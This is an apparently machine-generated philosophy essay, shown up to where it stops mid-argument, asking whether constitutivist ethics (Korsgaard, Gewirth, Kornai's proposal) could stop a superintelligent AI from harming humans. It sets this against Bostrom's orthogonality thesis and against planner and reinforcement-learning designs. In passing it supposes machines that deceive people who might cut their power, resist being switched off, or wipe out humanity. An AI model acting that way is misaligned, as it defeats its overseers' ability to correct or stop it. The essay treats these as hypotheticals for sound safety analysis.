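# Whether a dangerous AI must be a rational agent in the constitutivist sense

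## Constitutivism and the hope that reason would restrain a machine

Constitutivism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which certain norms have authority over a being simply because it acts, or because it is an agent, whatever it wants. On the more ambitious versions these include moral norms, so anything that acts for reasons is already committed to treating others decently, even if it does not recognize this. Philosophers developed the view to answer human sceptics who ask why anyone should be moral, but it has since been applied to artificial intelligence. Many researchers worry that an AI much more capable than people could pursue aims that leave no room for them. Constitutivists appear to have a reassuring reply, which is that a machine that clever would be a rational agent, and rational agents must respect humanity. One can accept the philosophy behind this reply and still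 ask whether it would protect anyone from such a machine.

### The comparison with chess

The rules of chess bind anyone playing chess. Someone who slides a rook along a diagonal has stopped playing. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, points out that playing chess also requires an aim. A person who moves the pieces legally but doesn't try for checkmate, or at least a draw, isn't really playing either. So every chess player aims at checkmate, and therefore has a reason to make moves that bring it nearer and to avoid moves that put it at risk.

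More precisely, he says that an activity has a *constitutive aim* when every instance of it aims at some goal, and aiming at that goal is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. To derive norms from this, he adds a principle he calls Success: if something aims at a goal, that goal is a standard of success for it and gives rise to reasons. He admits that a constitutivist needs some argument for this principle. One objection is that people sometimes play a game to lose, as a parent might against a child. He answers that the parent is playing a more complicated variant of the game, in which a further aim overrides the constitutive one.

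Constitutivists say the same of acting in general. If there is some feature that every action must have in order to be an action, and if that feature sets a standard, then the standard applies to everyone who does anything at all. Katsafanas regards finding such a feature as the hardest part of the theory, since robbing a convenience store and brushing one's teeth do not obviously share an aim. On one point, though, acting suits the constitutivist better than chess does. A player can get up and leave the board, whereas a person who resolves to do nothing has thereby chosen to do something. (The best-known challenge on this point is David Enoch's "shmagent", a being very like an agent that lacks whatever agency requires.)

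Constitutivists disagree about how much follows from the nature of agency. In Katsafanas's survey, David Velleman holds that action aims at self-understanding, and Sharon Street holds that the standpoint of a valuing creature requires only that its values cohere. Neither requirement would help much against a hostile machine, which might understand itself perfectly and have coherent but murderous values. Christine Korsgaard, the most ambitious of the group, argues that the principle built into action is Kant's Categorical Imperative, the requirement to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow.

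Another formulation of the Categorical Imperative, which Korsgaard calls the Formula of Humanity in *Fellow Creatures*, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. Kant uses "humanity" to mean rational nature, so the formula isn't restricted to one biological species. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard traces this requirement to ordinary pursuits. When we treat what is good for us as worth pursuing, she argues, we express a value that we necessarily place on ourselves. The remaining step is that valuing humanity in one's own person entails valuing it in other people, which Ben-Moshe, in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, calls the Universality of Humanity Claim. He notes that critics have repeatedly attacked Korsgaard's defence of it, which relies on the idea that reasons are essentially public.

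Suppose the critics are wrong. Then a rational agent, merely by being one, is committed to valuing every other rational agent, including humans, as an end. This is about as strong a conclusion as any constitutivist has drawn, and it offers the best hope that reason would protect us from a machine.

### Why the orthogonality thesis concerns intelligence

The worry about machines usually starts from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Its *orthogonality thesis* is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal", where a final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. We can conceive of an artificial mind whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks such a mind would be easier to build than one with human values.

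Bostrom acknowledges some exceptions to his orthogonality thesis. A very dim system might have no room for very complex motives, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. He also says that his claim is about logical possibility and does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) takes the words "more or less" in the thesis as a sign that Bostrom meant to describe what we should typically expect. It distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak version, on which almost any pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paper's counterexamples depend on the machine's environment, so they count only against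 the strong version. The weak version is enough to show that intelligence alone guarantees nothing about goals, though it leaves open which pairings are possible in our world.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends a narrower claim, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that checking them would cripple the agent. For the remaining goals, he lists what someone who denies the thesis would have to believe. They would have to believe that there is some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could have, that a human society strongly motivated to build such an algorithm would fail even with a million years and vast resources, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce one. These are very strong things to believe about an ordinary goal, so the burden of proof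 seems to fall on the denier. Armstrong concedes that his case does not prove the thesis for machines that people could build, although he thinks it makes the thesis more likely to hold for them.

Bostrom's choice of the word "intelligence" matters a good deal for the constitutivist. He uses it to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers use that word to mean more than this, and he illustrates the difference with a character from Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since he needs only the claim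 that the man could still be intelligent and plan with great skill.

Bostrom then applies the same point to morality. Even if there are objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and feel moved to act on, he argues, the orthogonality thesis could survive, because a system might have "impeccable instrumental rationality" and yet lack "some other faculty constitutive of rationality proper". He focuses on instrumental rationality because it is the most useful kind for predicting what a system will do. He adds that questions about whether a system's conduct counts as rational or justified should not lead us to overlook the possibility of systems that fail such standards and are still very powerful.

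A constitutivist can accept all of this. Constitutivism is about rational agents and the orthogonality thesis is about intelligent ones, so they conflict only if enough intelligence brings rational agency with it. Bostrom's remark about the missing faculty is also conditional. He says the thesis could hold if a system could be brilliant at planning without that faculty. This distinguishes planning ability from the faculty, but showing that such a system is possible takes further argument.

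### Chalmers on Hume and Kant

Two years earlier, David Chalmers (2010) described in *The Singularity* what would follow if the gap were empty. He was writing about the *intelligence explosion*, an idea the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965. A machine better than humans at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same, and so on until the machines were far more intelligent than humans. Chalmers asked how this would affect the machines' values, and he found two views on the question in the history of philosophy.

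In Hume's view, value is independent of reason, so a system could value anything, however intelligent and rational it is. In Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant is right, and intelligence goes along with rationality, then an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion". The resulting machines would be supermoral as well as superintelligent, and presumably benign. But Chalmers noticed that such machines might reject irrational values their makers had given them, which would make it harder for people to determine the values of later generations of machines.

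He did not put much weight on the hope, and he raised a doubt at each joint:

- Intelligence and rationality might come apart.
- Kant might have in mind a special sort of rationality with morality already mixed in, and that sort need not rise with intelligence.
- Intelligence might affect values without pushing them towards morality.
- One might simply reject Kant's claims.

Granting the strongest form of constitutivism removes the last doubt. It also removes most of the third, since it settles what rational agency demands. The first two remain, and the second becomes more pressing. A constitutivist who derives morality from agency has to begin with a rich notion of agency, and the richer the notion, the less obvious it is that a system would become an agent in that sense by getting better at planning.

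Chalmers said that his own sympathies lay more with Hume, though he could not be certain. He wrote that designs in which goals are separate from reasoning are certainly possible, at least in limited systems, but that it is not obvious that every AI will have such a design, or that it would be an effective route to AI. This leaves room for a constitutivist to suggest that purely Humean designs may work only in limited systems, and that any really capable machine may be built more like us.

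A related argument shows how the hope can fail even on assumptions that favour it. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reconstructs this argument from the work of Olle Häggström. Suppose that objective moral truths exist, as moral realism holds, and that a superintelligence could know them. Suppose also that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be their duty feels some motivation to do it, a view called *moral internalism*. A superintelligence would then know its duty and have some motivation to do it. Realism and internalism both have substantial support among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41 per cent towards internalism.

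Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of what any particular mind will do. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist can say that it was never making a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung observes, "is not comforting". Constitutivism faces the same difficulty. If a machine wipes out humanity without any respect for persons, a constitutivist may be able to conclude that it was not a rational agent, or that it was a defective one. That conclusion might be correct, but it would not have protected anyone.

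### The protective argument in four steps

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, offered an argument of this kind as a serious safety proposal. He wanted a guarantee that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with at least human-level ability across the board) would pose no existential threat. He took his moral theory from Alan Gewirth, whose 1978 book *Reason and Morality* starts from the bare fact of purposive action, which places it close to constitutivism. Gewirth argues that an agent who acts voluntarily for a purpose must regard that purpose as good in some sense of its own. The agent could not act at all without some freedom and well-being, so it must regard those as necessary goods and claim a right to them. Since every other purposive agent has the same claim, Gewirth concludes that each agent must respect the freedom and well-being of those its actions affect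 as well as its own. He calls this rule the *principle of generic consistency*.

Kornai thinks that any AGI will satisfy the premises of Gewirth's argument "just by virtue of being AGI". He proposes to turn Gewirth's text into a proof that a computer can check. He hopes the result would limit machines in the way that mathematics prevents any machine, however clever and whatever its goals, from squaring the circle with ruler and compass.

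The comparison with geometry is too strong. Squaring the circle is impossible, but violating the principle of generic consistency is at worst inconsistent, and many agents are inconsistent. Kornai himself writes that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that purposive agents live with it all the time.

Kornai's treatment of the first step is weaker. He allows that the capacity to reason in Gewirth's sense may not be necessary for AGI, but he argues that people have little to fear from an intelligence that cannot reason abstractly. But he defines abstract reasoning as only the use of an internal model to predict the results of actions, and his example is the chess program Rybka, which presumably has no commitment to anyone's freedom. A system could therefore be dangerous by Kornai's standard and still be far from able to follow Gewirth's proof. Bostrom had described this possibility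 two years before.

With the details of Gewirth and Korsgaard stripped away, the protective argument has this form:

1. The dangerous system is a rational agent.
2. Rational agents have a commitment to respect humans.
3. Agents with that commitment act accordingly.
4. So the system will not destroy us.

Step 2 is the constitutivist's contribution, and I grant it from here on. Steps 1 and 3 still need testing, and both have to hold very widely. Chalmers spoke of intelligence correlating with rationality, but a correlation would not be enough, because a single powerful exception could be dangerous.

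The argument also needs "rational agent" to mean the same thing in step 1 and step 2. A constitutivist could make step 1 easy by counting anything that pursues goals as an agent, but then step 2 would have to hold for the chess program Rybka too, and nobody has shown that playing chess well commits a program to respecting persons. If agency instead requires something richer, such as a capacity to step back from one's impulses and choose among them, step 2 looks far more plausible, but step 1 becomes a substantial claim about how particular machines work. Step 3 has a different problem, because an agent can fail to meet a standard it has, as a chess player does when blundering away a won game. A commitment to respect humans would protect them only as far as the agent lived up to it.

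## What a system needs to count as a rational agent

Engineers call almost any program that takes actions an "agent" and seldom define the word. Constitutivists use it more narrowly, though they disagree about how narrowly. A machine may therefore be an agent in the engineer's sense without being one of the beings that, according to constitutivists, have a commitment to respect people.

### Agents that merely pursue goals

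The engineer's sense can be made precise with a definition that Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, takes from *Group Agency*, by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. On this definition, an agent has states that represent how things are in its environment, motivational states that specify how it requires things to be, and the ability to process the two together so that it intervenes when its environment doesn't match the specification. List and Pettit's example is a simple robot. Dai's is a robot arm controlled by a model that handles images and text. The arm represents its surroundings through the model's internal states and the current camera picture. Its motivational state is an instruction, such as to move a bowl to the sink, and it intervenes by picking up the bowl. The arm can meet this definition without having any view about where bowls belong.

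Some philosophers divide agency into dimensions. According to Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), Dung names five: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, generality and the complexity of a system's goals. Such lists help regulators compare systems, since a narrow but highly autonomous system needs different oversight from a versatile one that waits for instructions. But a system could score highly on most of these dimensions without ever considering whether its goals are worth pursuing.

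List and Pettit think an agent is morally responsible only if it faces a choice between right and wrong, has the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and controls which option it takes. Their simple robot is an agent, but there would be no point in blaming it. Dai contrasts their functional view with one she calls *volitional*, drawn from Charles Taylor, on which an agent actively makes decisions in accordance with its own desires. She concludes that AI systems are not agents at all.

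A definition of agency can also be demanding without involving morality. Fourie describes the *enactivists*, who hold that only something organised like a living thing can be an agent. It must maintain its own boundary, have norms that come from what it needs to keep existing, and actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. Two enactivists, Barandiaran and Almendros, conclude that current language models fail this test. A bacterium arguably passes it, though we don't expect bacteria to respect persons.

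Constitutivists need agents who can respond to reasons. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, describes full-fledged agency as the capacity to shape one's conduct by appreciating reasons for action, and to ask others for their reasons and give one's own. He thinks all constitutivists accept this general description. There is a good reason for the robot arm to steer its bowl away from the edge of the table, but the arm can do so without appreciating that reason. Daniel Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that explains a thing's behaviour without the thing having to grasp it.

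Ferrero argues that agency is inescapable, because anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already exercising agency by asking. This is his reply to Enoch's shmagent. But he does not claim that everything is an agent, and he says that even human animals are not necessarily rational agents. He mentions "wantons", Harry Frankfurt's term for creatures that act on their desires without caring which desires move them. Wantons are indifferent to the standards of agency, and Ferrero thinks they cause constitutivism no trouble because they never enter the argument. This seems a fair reply to a sceptic, but it does not address the safety worry that a very powerful AI could be a wanton.

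### What the main theories require

Korsgaard sets the most demanding condition. *The Normative Constitution of Agency* (Korsgaard 2014) distinguishes two conceptions of agency. On a naturalistic conception, someone is an agent when certain of his own mental states cause his movements, which is close to List and Pettit's definition. On a normative conception, which Korsgaard favours, a person constitutes his own agency. He does this by choosing his actions in accordance with the principles of practical reason (Korsgaard 2008, *Introduction to The constitution of agency*).

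For example, someone might feel an impulse to open a letter addressed to a neighbour. Korsgaard thinks that human beings can step back from such an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To act, the person must then adopt a *maxim*, a principle that joins an action to its purpose, such as "I will open the letter to find out what my neighbour earns". In Korsgaard's view, other animals also act, but they rely much more on instinct and do not face this question in the same way.

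Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, reconstructs the rest of her argument in steps:

- To perform a human action, an agent must make herself a cause in the world.
- To do that she must be a unified whole, since otherwise some impulse inside her would be the cause.
- She unifies herself by willing according to maxims that she could will universally.
- The Categorical Imperative is the principle that requires such maxims, so it is the constitutive principle of her agency.

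Korsgaard argues that an agent must will her maxims as universal. If she willed a maxim for one occasion only, nothing would distinguish her from the impulse she was acting on, and she would be just a series of impulses. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* traces two principles to this view of agency. The hypothetical imperative, which requires taking the means to one's ends, holds because an agent must make herself the cause of her end. The categorical imperative comes from the further requirement that she herself, and not something in her, be the cause.

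Baiasu (2016), in *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy*, discusses Korsgaard's earlier description of a human being as "a reflective animal who needs reasons to act and to live". We can question any particular identity, as a Capulet might stop caring about being a Capulet after falling in love with a Montague, but we must act under some conception of who we are. Baiasu reads Korsgaard as saying that a person acquires a *moral* identity only by valuing this reflective nature, and that someone can have the nature without valuing it. If this is right, Korsgaard's moral conclusion would apply to a machine only if the machine could reflect and valued itself for being able to.

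Michael Smith starts from the idea that agents are a kind of thing with its own standard of excellence. We can tell a good toaster from a bad one by knowing what toasters are for, and Smith thinks we can tell a good agent from a bad one by knowing what agents do, which is to find out what the world is like and satisfy their desires in it. As Baiasu explains, Smith analyses an agent's reasons in terms of the desires of its idealised counterpart, an agent functioning optimally. He believes this counterpart would want to help other agents and avoid interfering with them. He criticises Korsgaard for starting from our essential identity, arguing that we are also essentially biological creatures, and that if our essence gave us reasons, the demands of reproduction might conflict with the demands of helping people. Baiasu thinks this misreads Korsgaard, because the identity she starts from is just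 that of a being who needs reasons and can question every other demand.

Katsafanas confines his claims to reflective action. He holds that whenever we act reflectively, we aim to act in a way we would still approve of if we understood our motives better. He also ascribes to us a Nietzschean aim of power, which means seeking out and overcoming resistance. These aims give us reasons to prefer some ends to others. A being that satisfied them could still be ruthless, because subduing a rival is one way of overcoming resistance.

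For Velleman, an agent must aim to make sense to itself. Someone who forgets, halfway down a street, why she set out will usually stop until she remembers. Velleman thinks this shows that we tend to do what we can understand ourselves as doing, given our idea of who we are. A system without a conception of itself could not have this aim.

Street requires only that a being value something. On her account, valuing an end is more than being drawn to it, because someone who values an end and sees that a certain step is necessary for it must take herself to have a reason for that step. The agent's other reasons depend on what she already values. Leffler, who thinks that moral requirements hold for everyone, says that views like Street's rest morality on "contingent desires or commitments that some agents may lack".

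Leffler's theory also starts with a modest condition. His agents have beliefs and desires and are subject to a requirement of instrumental rationality. If an agent desires something and believes that a certain step is the best means to it, the agent is irrational not to desire that step as a means. Leffler tries to derive a morality of cooperation from this starting point.

| Theory | What the being must do or have | What follows | A system it plainly excludes |
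|---|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | Step back from its impulses and unify itself by choosing a principle | The Categorical Imperative, including respect for humanity | A creature that always acts on its strongest impulse |
| Gewirth | Act voluntarily for purposes that it regards as good | Respect for the freedom and well-being of every purposive agent | A tool that carries out somebody else's purpose |
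| Smith | Belong to the kind "agent", with beliefs and desires | Reasons to help other agents and not to interfere with them | A clock |
| Katsafanas | Act reflectively, with the aims that reflective action has | Reasons to seek challenges and to act on motives that survive scrutiny | An animal that never considers its motives |
| Velleman | Aim to make sense to itself | Acting in ways that fit its idea of itself | A program with no conception of itself |
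| Street | Value something | Coherence among its values | A calculator |
| Leffler | Have beliefs and desires, and be answerable to instrumental rationality | Reasons to cooperate with other cooperative agents | A thermostat, if it has no beliefs |

### Why stricter conditions bind fewer machines

Leffler describes a difficulty for all these theories, which he calls the *problem of substantive assumptions*. A constitutivist who builds a lot into the notion of agency gives critics more to deny and makes her account less plausible, but if she builds in very little, it is hard to see how something as complex as morality could follow. Leffler argues that the leading constitutivists run into this problem by assuming too much.

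The soundness of constitutivism is not in dispute here, so we can ignore the loss of plausibility. But a stricter condition for agency has another drawback even if the constitutivist is right, because it may exclude some beings. Anything that meets a stricter condition also meets a laxer one, so every norm that follows from meeting the laxer condition also follows from meeting the stricter one. Making the condition stricter therefore never removes norms and may add some, but the norms may apply to fewer beings and never to more.

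Street imagines a community of creatures, something like bees, that value the others in the community but not themselves. She uses the example against Korsgaard's claim that anyone who values anything must value themselves, and Leffler finds it persuasive. But if Korsgaard is right, the bees don't really value anything in her sense, so they fall outside her theory. A swarm of machines devoted entirely to the swarm's output might fall outside it for the same reason, and then her conclusion would place no requirement on the swarm.

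*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) is at the far end, and defends its title by distinguishing free action from mere behaviour. It argues that anyone who acts on a reason must be able to believe that the reason would still hold if everyone who had it acted in the same way, and it derives principles of welfare and respect for autonomy from similar considerations. The paper concludes that all actions are ethical "if they are truly free actions and not mere behavior". This conclusion is as strong as one could want, but it is hard to see how anyone could rely on a machine's autonomy beforehand, because finding out whether it was autonomous would mean finding out whether it behaved ethically.

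The relation between strictness and scope doesn't prove that a weak condition can never support a moral conclusion, since mathematicians derive remarkable theorems from sparse axioms. Baiasu quotes Eric Wiland's comparison of people who claim to get reasons out of agency to people who claim to pull rabbits out of hats, and asks how the trick might work. The conclusion of a valid argument can't contain more than its premises do, so an argument that starts from a norm-free description of agency needs another premise linking agency to norms. Smith says that this link is analytic, meaning that it follows from the concepts involved. Baiasu replies that, in the ordinary sense of "analytic", such a link cannot produce new normative content.

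If Smith's theory is correct as it stands, though, it seems to avoid the trade-off, since having beliefs and desires is a fairly undemanding condition, while helping others and leaving them alone is a large part of morality. Leffler's theory has the same attraction. Both derive the moral content from an *idealised* agent. The machine itself needs only ordinary beliefs and desires, and its reasons depend on what a better version of it would want. But the actual machine need not want what its better version wants, or even have considered the matter. On such a theory, a paperclip maker could have excellent reasons to spare us, whether or not those reasons move it. Korsgaard's theory differs because her condition is something the agent does in the course of acting.

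Leffler's conclusion is also weaker than Korsgaard's. He argues that we have reasons to cooperate with *other cooperative agents* to satisfy our respective desires. People trying to switch a machine off might not count as cooperative from its point of view, and a safety argument particularly needs to cover them.

### Gewirth's argument and Kornai's machines

Gewirth has the best claim to have avoided the trade-off. He seems to require only that an agent act voluntarily for a purpose, and he concludes that it must respect the freedom and well-being of everyone else who does so. He tries to derive this conclusion from the agent's own commitments, without appealing to an idealised counterpart. He calls his approach the *dialectically necessary method*, in which the agent must accept each step from its own point of view. Kornai's summary of the argument stays in the first person until the agent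 has a *claim right* to its own freedom and well-being, meaning a right that others ought to honour, and only then extends the right to everyone else.

Kornai wanted a formal proof of this, and he soon got one. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write proofs and checks each step. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) adds that the automatic provers helped to find and repair minor flaws in Gewirth's reasoning. This was an achievement, since Gewirth's own version takes 380 pages and philosophers had argued for decades over whether it worked. But the proof starts from premises about an agent and does not establish which systems satisfy them.

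Kornai claimed that if the argument proved free of error, it would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any AGI able to comprehend it. Following the argument is not enough, however. The proof assistant Isabelle can verify every line of the proof, but it pursues no purpose of its own, so the conclusion doesn't apply to it. A more capable machine could likewise follow the proof as a piece of logic about a class of beings that it might not belong to. For Gewirth, comprehension matters only when a being can truthfully say "I do this for a purpose, and the purpose is good".

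The question is therefore whether *having* a purpose amounts to *valuing* it. The chess program Rybka evaluates positions and chooses moves that lead to better ones. We could call winning "good" by Rybka's definition if we mean only that it scores winning positions highly. Rybka also needs processor time and uncorrupted memory to win, so these are necessary goods for it in the same thin sense. Kornai encourages this reading by regarding Gewirth's freedom and well-being as a subset of the things that Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro expect almost any capable machine to pursue as means, such as its own survival and access to resources.

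The difficulty comes at the step to a claim right. A machine that needs electricity can guard its power supply, or deceive the people who might cut it off, without thinking that anyone *owes* it electricity. Gewirth argues that a person who refuses to claim any rights contradicts himself. If I deny that others ought to leave me my freedom, I must accept that they may take it away, which contradicts my view that I must have it. This argument has some force against someone who thinks in terms of what people may and may not do, but a planner can predict and prevent interference without thinking in those terms. Such a planner claims no right for itself, so it can deny us the same right without being inconsistent.

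One could respond that Gewirth means more by "good" than a high score, and that the agent must judge its purpose worth pursuing in a way that commits it to judgements about what others should do. On this reading the later steps look much stronger, but the condition is no longer thin. It requires something like Korsgaard's reflective agent, and Rybka does not meet it. The same trade-off therefore appears within Gewirth's argument, where the two meanings of "good" hide it. A machine might also use moral language fluently without making moral judgements, just as an anthropologist can explain which foods a community forbids, and predict who will object when someone eats them, while thinking there is nothing wrong with the food.

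In his 2014 paper, Kornai limits Gewirth's argument to beings with free will. He says that something which takes the same steps "without a voluntarily selected goal" is an instrument. He thinks the difference is clear from the inside but admits that it may be very hard to tell the two apart by watching. This is a problem for a safety guarantee, because we would be the ones watching. He then proposes an easier test, on which a machine has the essential features of agency if it is capable of *nondeterministic computation* in the standard technical sense, meaning that the program's current state allows more than one next step. But a chess program that chose at random between equally good moves would pass this test without having chosen to play chess.

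The test had changed by the time of Kornai's 2025 lecture slides, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, which use the distinction in games between players and computer-controlled characters. A player will admit that it can set its own goals and reason, and by doing so it submits to Gewirth's principle. "All it takes is a speech act", Kornai writes. He thinks that turning a language model into a player would not be hard, but he observes that developers generally train current models not to admit that they can set their own goals.

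If the declaration is what binds a system, then a company could release its machine from the principle by training it to keep quiet. If the declaration is only evidence of some underlying capacity, we need to know what that capacity is and whether a model that produces the sentence has it, since training can make a model print almost any sentence about itself. Gewirth's dialectical method suits a conversation between people, where the sceptic has to say something and is usually sincere about having purposes. It works much less well for a system that stays silent or whose answers reflect whatever its developers rewarded.

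An earlier paper, *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023), comes closer to treating rational agency as something engineers would have to build. It argues for tying a machine's ethics to its rationality, on the grounds that alignment with human values may fade as machines develop while their rationality can only increase. But it recognises that a machine may contain both a deductive component that can follow Gewirth's proof and a component that maximises some measure of utility. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori call the question of which should control the other "Hume's problem", and suggest that the deductive principle may need to override the machine's equivalent of passions. They do not claim to know how to arrange this, and propose experimenting with different designs in a closed environment where a system can only prove theorems. If being an AGI were enough to make a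 machine safe, as Kornai had hoped in 2014, it wouldn't matter much which component was in charge.

Kornai accepted that some dangerous machines would not be agents. He wrote in 2014 that the primary threat comes from semi-autonomous systems, and that a system that cannot override its compulsions is really an instrument, for which its creator bears full responsibility. His solution was for more rational machines to restrain less rational ones, much as competent people tend to restrain incompetent ones. To secure this, he hoped for a further theorem that no system of logic could prove more than its rivals without also proving Gewirth's principle, which would give machines that respected the principle an evolutionary advantage. He called his remarks on this "rather speculative", and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked a proof of Gewirth's principle, not of the theorem about competing logics.

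Kornai also saw that the condition for agency affects who is protected. Gewirth's principle requires an agent to respect *other purposive agents*, so a machine has to recognise humans as such before the principle can protect them. Kornai notes that few people have qualms about poisoning termites, and he asks what would stop an AGI from deciding that humans don't count as agents either. He suggests building the ability to recognise agents deep into the machine, or proving that any agent ought to equip itself with that ability, but he offers no such proof. A looser test for recognising agents would help, since a machine that treated anything resembling an agent as one would be more likely to spare us. The stricter the condition, the more easily a very intelligent machine could conclude that human reflection doesn't meet it.

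## Planners and trained networks that do not govern themselves

Whether a machine meets any of these conditions depends on how it works. Two especially common designs for pursuing goals are planners and networks trained by reinforcement learning. A planner predicts the results of possible actions and takes the one whose result scores best. A trained network may act without making such predictions, because training has shaped its responses directly. Neither design needs a part that decides whether its goal is worth pursuing.

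### How a planner uses its score

Suppose a bakery owns a robot cart that delivers forty loaves to forty houses before eight in the morning. The engineers have given the cart a score of one point for each loaf that arrives on time. The cart then repeats this cycle:

1. It observes. Cameras and a clock update its record of where it is, which houses are still waiting and how heavy the traffic is.
2. It generates candidate plans, such as following the high street or cutting across a garden.
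3. It predicts what would happen under each plan, usually as several possible outcomes with a probability for each.
4. It scores the outcomes and combines the scores for each plan.
5. It carries out the first part of the best plan and observes again.

If $P(o \mid p)$ is the probability that plan $p$ leads to outcome $o$, and $U(o)$ is the score of that outcome, the cart picks the plan with the largest value of

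$$\sum_o P(o \mid p)\,U(o).$$

Suppose the high street offers a 90 per cent chance that all forty loaves arrive on time and a 10 per cent chance that only twenty-five do. Its expected score is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 25, or 38.5. The garden route always gets all forty there on time and scores 40, so the cart takes it and drives over somebody's seedlings. If the engineers deduct five points for a ruined flower bed, the garden route's score falls to 35 and the cart takes the high street. If they deduct only one point, the garden route scores 39 and the cart still takes it.

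The score affects more than step 4. A planner can't examine every possible plan, so it concentrates on plans like those that have scored well before. It looks closely at things that might change the score, such as road junctions, but not at the colour of people's front doors. The cart treats a delivery as having gone wrong when the expected score drops. It uses the score throughout but never checks whether the score is a good one.

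A planner with enough access to its own software could include rewriting its score among its candidate plans, but this would not amount to questioning the score. It would evaluate the rewrite as it evaluates any other plan, by predicting the outcome and applying its *present* score. If a cart whose score took account of flowers would deliver fewer loaves, the planner would reject the rewrite.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a planner that has to learn what its objective is. As Wright and Sparks (2023) explain in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Russell calls the usual design the "standard model" and thinks it has a King Midas problem, because we can rarely specify what we want precisely enough to avoid harmful surprises. His machines would pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are, which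 would give them some incentive to ask before acting and to let people switch them off.

A cart of this kind that served only the baker might stop at the garden gate and send him a message. This would be better for the seedlings, but the cart would only be asking what the baker wants. If he replied that he had never liked that gardener, the cart would drive through. Wright and Sparks similarly complain that what people want is sometimes not a good thing to do, and they think a machine should be able to assess for itself which ends are good.

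### Networks trained by reinforcement learning

The bakery could also manage without a planner. In reinforcement learning, engineers let a neural network control the cart, usually in a simulation, and a training program gives it a numerical reward when things go well. The network takes in the camera picture and assigns a probability to each available action, such as turning left or stopping. At first these probabilities are close to arbitrary. After each practice round, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called *weights*. If the round earned more reward than usual, the actions that the network took become more probable in similar situations, and if it earned less, they become less probable. In one of the simplest versions, the change in the weights $\theta$ is

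$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gave to the action it took in situation $s_t$, $R$ is the reward for the round, $b$ is a typical reward, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to move the weights to make those actions more probable.

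After enough rounds, the engineers stop the training and install the network in a real cart. The network no longer needs the reward, and it need not compare plans or predict anything. When it receives a picture of a garden gate, it turns the cart left. Engineers call this trained mapping from situations to actions a *policy*. The policy need not contain the number of loaves delivered or any other statement of its purpose.

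We infer from this cart's behaviour that it aims to deliver bread, but other aims may fit the same behaviour. Suppose that in every practice round, the houses that had ordered bread were also the ones with a lit porch lamp. Going to the houses that ordered and going to the lit porches would earn the same reward, so the engineers could not tell from the practice rounds which they had taught. They might find out only when a customer who had ordered bread forgot to switch on the lamp.

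In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard describes a similar uncertainty about a dumb fish that keeps biting at a piece of tinsel floating on the water. She thinks it hardly matters whether we say this fish is trying to eat or just snapping at something bright. A smarter fish gives up as soon as it perceives that the tinsel is inedible, so we can say it was after food. In her view these cases lie on a continuum, and the better an animal can adjust its actions to its end, the more reason we have to distinguish that end from the biological function of the behaviour.

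We could test the cart the same way, by seeing whether it leaves a lit porch when nobody there wants bread. If it did, we would have some reason to think that bread was its goal. But this wouldn't show that the network could ask whether to deliver bread, any more than the smart fish asks whether to eat.

A large network may also learn to do something like planning internally, though nobody wrote a planner into it. What is true of the planner would then also be true of the network, except that nobody chose the network's score and the engineers might find it hard to discover.

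### Testing both designs against the conditions for agency

According to Korsgaard, a non-rational animal can hold back from one instinctive response because another is stronger. A rational animal can also set her instinctive responses aside altogether because she judges that she ought to. The planner turns down plans in the way the non-rational animal holds back. When the cart considers crossing the garden and then doesn't, it can look as if it has stepped back from an impulse and so met Korsgaard's condition, but the five-point deduction has only made another option outweigh crossing.

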